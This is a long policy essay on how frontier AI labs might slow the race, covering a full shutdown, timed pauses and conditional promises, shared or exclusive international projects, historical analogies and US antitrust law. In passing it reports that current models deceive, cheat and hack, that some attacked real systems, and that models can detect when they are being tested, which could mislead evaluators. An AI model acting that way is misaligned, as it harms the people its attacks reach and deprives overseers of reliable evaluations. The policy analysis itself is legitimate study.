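The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that observers widely consider Anthropic's condition for a pause almost impossible to meet soon. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that neither company had committed itself to anything. When asked on CNN whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, Clark began by saying that the company had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it."

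### The case for closing

Michael Dickens wants a frontier AI company to close and announce that it doesn't want to build the thing that kills everyone. He doubts that "someone else will build it" would still be true after that. Governments would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars shutting down because it considered its product a threat to human survival. Other labs say they would slow down if their rivals did, and one rival would have stopped.

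Dickens doesn't expect a shutdown by itself to produce good laws or cooperation. He thinks a shutdown would probably fail, but that racing while doing some safety research on the side is even less likely to work. If competition already prevents the labs from slowing down, he sees no reason to expect that they will be able to slow down later, when the work is more dangerous.

An obvious objection is that the most careful lab would have to give up its safety research. Dickens thinks this research is doing little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He also suggests that the lab could instead spend its entire budget on safety research and global coordination until the money runs out.

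For Anthropic, that could take years. Its reserves in June 2026 and the proceeds of its flotation came to roughly $200 billion. That would cover its compute for about five years at its third-quarter rate of spending, or for just under three years at $70 billion a year, which is about what it owes for infrastructure in the next twelve months. Safety research used 6 per cent of its AI research compute in the sample week, so moving all of that compute to safety would give safety research about 16 times as much. Safety research wouldn't progress 16 times as fast, because it also needs people with the right skills, but no independent safety organisation has had anything close to these resources.

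Investors might sue, though Dickens believes a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic could legally choose to close. He also thinks fear of a lawsuit is a terrible reason to risk everyone's lives.

### A pause of three months

One critic of Anthropic's June essay has proposed a less drastic step, in which Anthropic would stop all capability research for about three months and put all its resources into safety. It would let outsiders verify this, explain publicly that it saw a significant risk of accidentally creating an AI nobody could control, and ask other labs to join in.

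The proposal assumes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be under enormous pressure to follow, since Altman and Hassabis have both suggested they would stop if others did. Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs might carry on, but the critic thinks they couldn't catch up much in three months. This reasoning is the weakest part of the plan, because Altman and Hassabis were talking about everybody stopping, not one rival, and the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't join, Anthropic could lose its lead to either of them.

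Three months would also be too short to solve alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, still wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious before negotiations. If China kept racing, the group would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, a short pause would be useful mainly because it might lead to talks.

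### When a responsible developer should stop racing

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) falls between Anthropic's position and Dickens's. Clymer, a safety researcher, argues that a developer that cares about extreme risks and has less careful rivals should scale up aggressively until its AI is meaningfully speeding up AI software research. Until then, its safety staff should mostly warn people about the risks, tighten security and prepare to use AI for safety research.

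After that, Clymer describes three outcomes the developer could aim for. It could build AI trustworthy and capable enough to take over from human safety researchers. It could help bring about a long, coordinated pause. Or it could give up its position at the frontier, which Clymer calls self-destruction. A developer might reasonably choose this last option if it could no longer keep up safely but could still make people listen.

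Anthropic may already have reached Clymer's turning point, judging by METR's study of the company's research speed, though people can disagree about how much acceleration should count. The company has begun to move staff as the plan implies. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following.

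### Would outsiders see the cost?

Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for anyone who didn't mean it. Closing Anthropic would qualify, since its owners would lose a company worth about $2 trillion. About 40 per cent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, Axios reports, so a shutdown could cause a crash. A crash would get the government's attention, but officials might focus on calming investors and keeping the other labs in business.

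A pause is much harder to see. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, applied to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. In late November, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But outsiders had never seen the original schedule. Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something, since a false statement in its prospectus would be a legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to resume.

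The delay was also a small sacrifice. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which is probably slightly too low. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, because an index provider was adding the company to its funds' benchmarks that day, but investors plainly didn't treat the delay as a serious loss.

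Amodei also announced an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Lifland calculates that if the company followed this rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. The rule would delay automation more than the six-week delay does, although it attracted less attention, so a lab that chose its restraint for publicity might choose a less effective kind.

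### Conviction or business failure?

People would also have to believe the lab's reasons. If a struggling company closed and cited the danger of AI, many would conclude that it had run out of money and wanted a noble excuse. Probably only OpenAI and Anthropic are well known and successful enough for a shutdown to persuade the wider public. A lab that wanted to send this signal would have to close while its business was thriving, when its staff and investors had the most to lose.

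Anthropic's June essay drew suspicion about the company's motives. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers suspected hype, because the company had filed confidentially for a share sale days earlier. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the timing, so at least some people in China, whose cooperation a global pause would need, had seen the commercial motive. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

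A company may sell more shares by talking about danger but not by shutting down, so these doubts are a stronger objection to mere statements than to a shutdown. Short pauses are more ambiguous. After OpenAI's pause in August, Albergotti (2026) suggested in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that the company was simply fixing an unreliable product, as any sensible business would.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the best precedent for a lab giving up a competitive advantage and governments responding to the signal. Amodei later wrote, according to Tech Trenches, that holding it back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Axios reports that the news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, and that the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute.

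The model's hacking ability might have alarmed governments even if Anthropic had released it. The danger was specific, and software companies could confirm it by checking the flaws Mythos had found. A lab that stopped because it feared losing control of a future system would have less evidence to show governments. It could strengthen its case by publishing its worst test results, which it would no longer have a commercial reason to keep private.

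Rivals' responses are harder to interpret. About two weeks after OpenAI announced a two-week pause, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. But both companies' models had recently attacked real systems, so Anthropic had reason enough to pause without OpenAI's example. In November OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay with an essay on limits to superintelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports no matching delay by OpenAI.

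### Where would the staff and chips go?

If Anthropic closed, rivals would try to hire the people who train its models, and California law makes it very hard for an employer to stop staff from joining a competitor. This could happen fast. During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Microsoft was ready within days to hire nearly the whole company. Some researchers who had joined Anthropic for safety reasons might go to METR, AISI or a government instead, but those organisations couldn't absorb thousands of people.

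The lab's chips would also go to other users. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from other companies, including some competitors, and the whole industry is short of capacity. If Anthropic stopped paying, its suppliers could soon rent the machines to somebody else. Its model weights would be among its most valuable assets, so its creditors would want to sell them. A lab that closed for safety reasons would have to delete the weights or arrange secure storage for them before it lost control of them.

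Dickens's alternative would keep more of the lab's staff and chips from its rivals than immediate closure would. While the lab still had money, it could keep paying its staff and use its chips for safety research. Some employees would leave anyway, particularly those who wanted to build stronger models or whose shares had lost most of their value. The lab could also continue to sell its existing models, which would pay for more years of research, though its customers would gradually switch to better ones.

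Bueno de Mesquita's team found that the race would be safer even if rivals took over everything the departing lab had, but they modelled all firms as alike. If the lab that left had been unusually careful, its engineers would end up working under managers who took more risks.

### Now or later?

A lab can shut down only once, so supporters of waiting argue that it should wait until a shutdown is most likely to work. More researchers at more labs are becoming worried, and a pause that would have looked eccentric in 2023 might now persuade others to join. Until then, the lab can use its money and reputation to build relationships with governments. A lab can repeat a temporary pause, but if it restarts having achieved little, people may take its next warning less seriously.

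Amodei adds that early pauses would have achieved little. In his September essay he compared studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reason to think that slowing down is more useful now than it would have been in 2023, but it doesn't explain why a lab should wait any longer to do it.

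A lab that plans to stop later may keep putting it off, because it can always find a reason to think that next year would be better. Dickens therefore asks labs that might stop one day to say what would make them do it, and how anyone would know. Amodei has written that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice in time. The people making that judgement would also be in the middle of a race, and most of their wealth and reputation would depend on the answer.

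### Three ways to stop

| | Full shutdown | Timed pause | Promise to stop if others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the lab | Nearly everything | Part or all of its lead | Nothing until others agree |
| What outsiders can see | The closure, though not necessarily what happens to the weights | Little, without evaluators inside | Only the promise |
| What rivals gain | Customers, and probably staff and chips | Time to catch up | Nothing |
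| Can the lab try again? | No | Yes, but with less effect if nothing comes of it | Yes, it can stand for years |
| Main way it could fail | Governments help other labs to fill the gap | Nobody joins | Somebody always refuses |

A timed pause with outside checks seems the best of these for testing whether other labs would follow. The lab would give up enough for the pause to be taken seriously, and could resume if no others joined. It should decide beforehand what it will do with the time and what result would justify restarting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the pauses so far were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than improvised decisions.

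Conditional promises would be more convincing if breaking them were expensive. Anthropic could name the rivals that would have to stop first, publish the evidence it would accept that they had, and sign a contract that let outsiders sue if it didn't then stop too. A commenter on the June essay suggested a similar arrangement for the company's safety policy, in which outsiders would pay a very large sum for the right to sue if Anthropic broke or changed the policy within five years. For now, other labs have only Anthropic's word, and less than four months before it published this promise, it had dropped an earlier promise to pause.

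## Would a shared or government-run project do better than a private one?

Promises between rival labs are fragile because each lab keeps its own staff, chips and investors, and can back out. A shared project would move some or all of the work into one joint body. People have proposed such bodies for very different purposes, sometimes under the same name.

| Design | Who trains frontier models? | Who may see them? | May rivals continue outside? |
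|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-research body, such as the proposed AI Safety Project | The companies | The body's researchers, if the companies agree | Yes |
| Joint development project, as in some versions of "CERN for AI" | The project and the companies | The members decide for the project's models, and each company for its own | Yes |
| Exclusive project, such as the "Island" or MAGIC | Only the project | Its staff, and outsiders once the project judges a model safe | No |

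The last column, which shows whether rivals may continue, matters most. If they may, the race goes on, but if they must stop, whoever runs the project controls the most powerful AI in the world and has no competitor.

### A safety laboratory beside the companies

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an AI Safety Project similar to CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. The project would have its own engineers and large amounts of compute, while companies would continue to train frontier models and give it access by agreement. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, expected the US and British governments, AI labs and civil society groups to start it, with other countries joining later. The project would publish its safety findings and could attract members by licensing any commercially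 valuable inventions to them cheaply.

The main argument for a shared project is that safety research is a public good. Everybody benefits from a method that makes AI safer, so each company and country is tempted to let somebody else pay for it. A joint budget reduces that temptation, and a famous international laboratory might also attract scientists who would not otherwise work on safety.

However, Ho and colleagues worried that the project would draw safety researchers out of the labs, where they learn how developers build models and can influence the work. They suggested letting researchers hold posts at both. That would keep some expertise inside the companies, but a lab might not want a rival's employee studying its unreleased models.

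They were also concerned about access, because a researcher with enough of it could copy a model or learn how to build a similar one. The project could limit its membership, divide up sensitive information and give each team only the access it needs. For example, someone studying a model's inner workings needs its weights, but may be able to use an older model. These precautions conflict with the aim of broad membership, because American labs would be least willing to admit researchers from China, the country whose cooperation would matter most.

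Ho and colleagues left open whether such a project would be the best way to pursue safety research. They rated research a "maybe" for ensuring that countries develop and use AI safely, but gave setting international standards a "yes". A laboratory that discovers a better safety method may have no power to make companies use it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more hopeful about joint research. They argue that in a race between the United States and China, a country could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of its own AI. No government gains if a rival loses control, so each has a reason to share safety methods even with an enemy. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues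 therefore think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail. They would begin by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

This argument is strongest for methods with few drawbacks. A lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead less powerful, but monitoring like OpenAI's makes a model more expensive to run. A country that thinks it is in a race might accept the research but not use the expensive methods. It might also race faster because it felt safer, as the labs in Gan's model do.

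### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison with CERN to describe a plan for large computing centres that companies and scientists would share. Shared computers can help European developers catch up, but they give nobody a reason to slow down. Under more ambitious proposals for a CERN for AI, the shared institution would build advanced AI itself.

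Ho and colleagues also considered a body of this kind, which they called a Frontier AI Collaborative. Governments and companies would jointly develop advanced AI, or pay existing labs for it, and supply it to countries that could not afford their own. Access could be a reward for countries that accept safety rules. The Collaborative could also use its models to fix security flaws in important infrastructure and to study dangers before they appeared in other people's systems.

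An AI able to do all this would be dangerous if stolen or misused, and each additional country with access would make both more likely. Ho and colleagues suggested excluding governments likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, or requiring members to accept safety rules first.

Money would be another difficulty. CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, and Anthropic was spending about that much on compute every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026. A project with a budget like CERN's could do useful safety research, but it couldn't keep up with the leading companies.

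Even with enough money, a public project that worked slowly and carefully would be overtaken by companies that remained free to continue, and they would go on setting the pace. If it kept up with them, it would add another competitor, which most of the formal models predict would increase the danger. A public project might race less hard than another company because it would have no shareholders, but governments want economic growth, military power and prestige, and any of these can replace profit as a reason to race.

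The project would help more if it absorbed existing labs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies could do this by partnering with companies. If the partnership went well, private labs could join it fully, and manufacturers could sell it the most advanced chips first, or eventually sell them only to the partnership. Most of the largest training runs would then happen in one project instead of perhaps four. This would bring the allied countries close to an exclusive project without an immediate ban, but China would still be outside it.

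### Banning frontier work everywhere else

The investor Ian Hogarth proposed the "Island" in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023. Researchers trying to build AI far beyond human ability would have to work in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Governments would outlaw all other attempts, and companies could sell the results only after the researchers had proved them safe. Two months later, the British government chose Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became AISI, which has no power to ban AI development.

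Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis set out a more formal version that October in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would enforce a ban on everyone else, pay for the work and share the benefits fairly. Companies could still build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. The proposal did not cover the hardest part, which is persuading countries to accept the ban. Miotti now leads the campaign group ControlAI.

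An exclusive project could spend ten years on a safety problem without anybody overtaking it, because everyone else would be banned from frontier training. Countries could get much of the same benefit by banning frontier training for everyone and building nothing. The project would make a ban easier to accept, since countries that expect to share in safe, advanced AI have more reason to join and less reason to cheat.

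It also matters whether governments restrict AI before they start a shared project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one way to relax an existing agreement. The signatories would allow one monitored project to proceed while the original limits still applied to everyone else. If the project started before the ban, it might have to race other developers for years while governments negotiated.

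Governments would also have to detect cheating on the ban. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but detection will get harder as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of the compute needed to train a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in four years, within reach of thousands of companies. Rendall and colleagues expect that people could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An exclusive project would therefore have limited time to make AI safe, or to develop defences against other people's AI, before the ban became very hard to enforce.

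*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the United States start developing better ways to verify a treaty even if it decides to build AGI in a single national project. A unit in a Department of Energy laboratory would do this work, including developing monitoring features built into chips, with help from Nvidia under a defence contract. This would keep open the option of switching from a fast national effort to an international delay. Verification is worth funding under any of these designs, since the labs' own conditional promises to pause also depend on it.

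### Who would control a single project?

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examined the case for merging Western efforts in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). Some of the likely effects point in both directions:

- **Racing.** Western labs would stop racing each other, but China might see the merger as a national push for dominance and speed up.
- **The West's lead.** A merged project could pool its chips, but would lose the spur of competition.
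- **Security.** The government could help guard one project better than several, but that project would be a more tempting target for spies.

Forethought saw a clearer effect on the concentration of power, which was its main reason for leaning tentatively against a merger. When several labs have similar models, customers can switch, staff can move to a rival, and a government can refuse one company's terms. A single project would remove these checks. If its AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, the few people in charge might no longer need much cooperation from anyone else.

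People who expect racing labs to lose control of AI may accept a dangerous concentration of power as the smaller risk, while those who think the labs will probably keep control have more reason to worry about who directs it. A race may not prevent concentrated power either, because one lab could win.

Several governments could share control of an international project, so that no single leader could direct its AI. But if most of its data centres were in the United States, an American government could seize them in a crisis, whatever the founding treaty required. Dividing the chips between countries, or requiring several governments to approve each major training run, would make this harder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* also warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of its member states.

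A national monopoly has fewer safeguards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead, use part of its lead to make AI safe, and then oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not start a war to prevent American dominance or refuse the regime's terms afterwards. It also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

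Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, because China shows little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If Rendall and colleagues are right, such a programme might prompt China to start racing.

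In *International AI projects and differential AI development* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, suggests a narrower monopoly, in which an international project would control only the most dangerous AI abilities, above all automating AI research. Companies could continue to develop helpful abilities, such as forecasting. A ban limited to dangerous abilities would cover less of the economy, so countries and companies would have less reason to resist it. The project would also hold less power.

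MacAskill is unsure whether developers can separate abilities in this way. Anthropic's Model 2 is unusually good at AI research for its general level, but a narrow monopoly needs the reverse, models that are broadly useful and poor at AI research. Such models may be difficult to build because writing software is a large part of AI research and also one of the most valuable things companies sell.

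### How well do CERN and the Manhattan Project fit?

Hogarth pointed to CERN as proof that governments can remove the profit motive from potentially dangerous research. People who want a fast national effort prefer the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An exclusive AI project would need some features of both.

| | CERN | Manhattan Project | Exclusive AI project |
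|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Publishes its results | Kept its work secret, though spies got in | Would have to guard its models but let outsiders check that they were safe |
| Rivalry | Other laboratories may compete | Raced against a feared German bomb | Would need every rival to stop |
| Control of results | Anyone can use the findings | The US government decided | Members would have to agree on who could use the models |

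CERN's founding convention of 1953 rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Member countries can therefore share all the results without helping each other build weapons. A shared AI project could publish its safety methods, but if it also published its model weights, anyone could run the AI that the project was supposed to contain.

CERN was never the only laboratory doing particle physics. Fermilab in the United States competed with it for decades, and nobody was in danger when one laboratory found a particle before the other. No company was making money from particle colliders when European governments founded CERN. A CERN for AI would have to compete with some of the world's most valuable companies, or take over their most important work.

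ITER, the other model that Ho and colleagues chose, shows that rival powers can build something expensive together, since its members include China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they hoped to start the machine in about 2016, but they now plan to begin research in 2034. A delay this long would do little harm to an exclusive AI project, which could use the time for safety research. But a project whose competitors were free to continue would be obsolete long before it opened.

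The Manhattan Project was much faster than ITER and much more secretive. Even so, Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. A secret AI project might also keep its lead for only a few years, and its secrecy would make it harder for outside scientists to find mistakes.

The project's scientists also found it hard to stop. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, but work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. In June 1945 a group of the project's scientists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, but it dropped two bombs there that August. AI researchers who joined a state project for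 safety reasons might have even less say over its results than they had at a company.

Junior partners had little say either. British scientists worked on the atomic bomb under a wartime agreement, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear information. Countries that contributed money and researchers to a US-led AI project would want their own copies of its models, or some other protection that a later American government couldn't remove.

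The Manhattan Project also had a different kind of goal, because its scientists could test whether a bomb exploded. In *Against the Manhattan Project framing of AI alignment*, Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung object to treating alignment as a similar problem, one that is mainly technical and has a clear point at which it is solved. Current models can often detect when they are being tested, so a project's researchers could believe they had succeeded when they hadn't.

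The closest precedent for MAGIC is the Baruch Plan, which failed. The United States presented it in 1946, proposing that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work worldwide. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. Neither side trusted the other enough to go first. Rendall and colleagues think an international AI monopoly would meet some of the same obstacles. An American government that believed it was ahead would probably want inspections before it gave up its lead, and China might well refuse inspections while America kept that lead.

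### What competition law lets labs do together

Labs that wanted to start a shared project without the government would have to consider competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some "per se", whatever the companies' motives, including agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output.

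Joint safety research is mostly permitted. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety tests are unlikely to raise serious concerns. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Six companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, also share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

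A 1993 law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives joint research extra protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research, and companies that notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product or divide a market. Two labs could therefore use it to study a dangerous ability together, but probably not to agree that neither would release a model with that ability.

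The legal risk of a pause depends on how the labs arrange it. The table gives Felstead's assessment of four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| How the pause would work | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because the labs have no agreement |
| Labs sign a contract to pause if a test finds a dangerous ability | High, because a court could treat it as a limit on output |
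| Each lab makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test would still stop the others |
| A law requires the labs to pause | None, if they only do what the law requires |

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause work also help to prove an illegal agreement. These features are firm commitments, a duty for labs to notify each other, checks, and penalties for cheating. Anthropic has described similar conditions for joining a pause. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it could raise the same problem, since the other project would have to agree to the help.

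A safety defence might fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competition over engineers' fees would endanger the public. A court might treat AI differently, but a lab's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue, and a lenient federal government could not stop them.

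The labs have already faced one such lawsuit. In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI*. They argued that the companies had made the agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and his rivals supported it. They said a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit for agreeing to slow* adds that the subscribers accept the need to slow down for safety but object to private companies arranging it among themselves.

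Public support for a rival's essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, especially since the companies kept releasing models. But even an unsuccessful case could make executives more careful about what they say to each other. Labs that wanted to merge all their frontier research would also face laws against monopolies and against mergers that reduce competition. An exclusive project would almost certainly need legislation to allow the merger and ban competing projects.

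### What governments did in 2026

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff had backed a bill in July to exempt labs that share information about threats. That exemption would help labs warn each other of an attack, but it would not cover an agreement to slow down.

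Competition officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest companies from new rivals. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department was also considering new guidance on what federal officials will tolerate, though customers could still sue.

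Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. That is reasonable for joint tests and incident reports. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that existing law only partly protects agreements about the pace of development, so labs would probably need government help to make one.

Governments did more for safety research than for joint development. In September, Canada and Germany promised money to LawZero, a body outside the competing labs. Ho and colleagues imagined something similar, but with a global membership rather than the backing of two countries. The White House Accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards. Neither step created a shared project to train frontier models, and neither limits what companies may build.

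An exclusive project would need far more agreement between the US and Chinese governments than either has shown. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. China Daily, a state newspaper, criticised Amodei's plan for labs in democratic countries to coordinate first, and wrote that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". It could make the same complaint about an AI project run by the United States and its allies.
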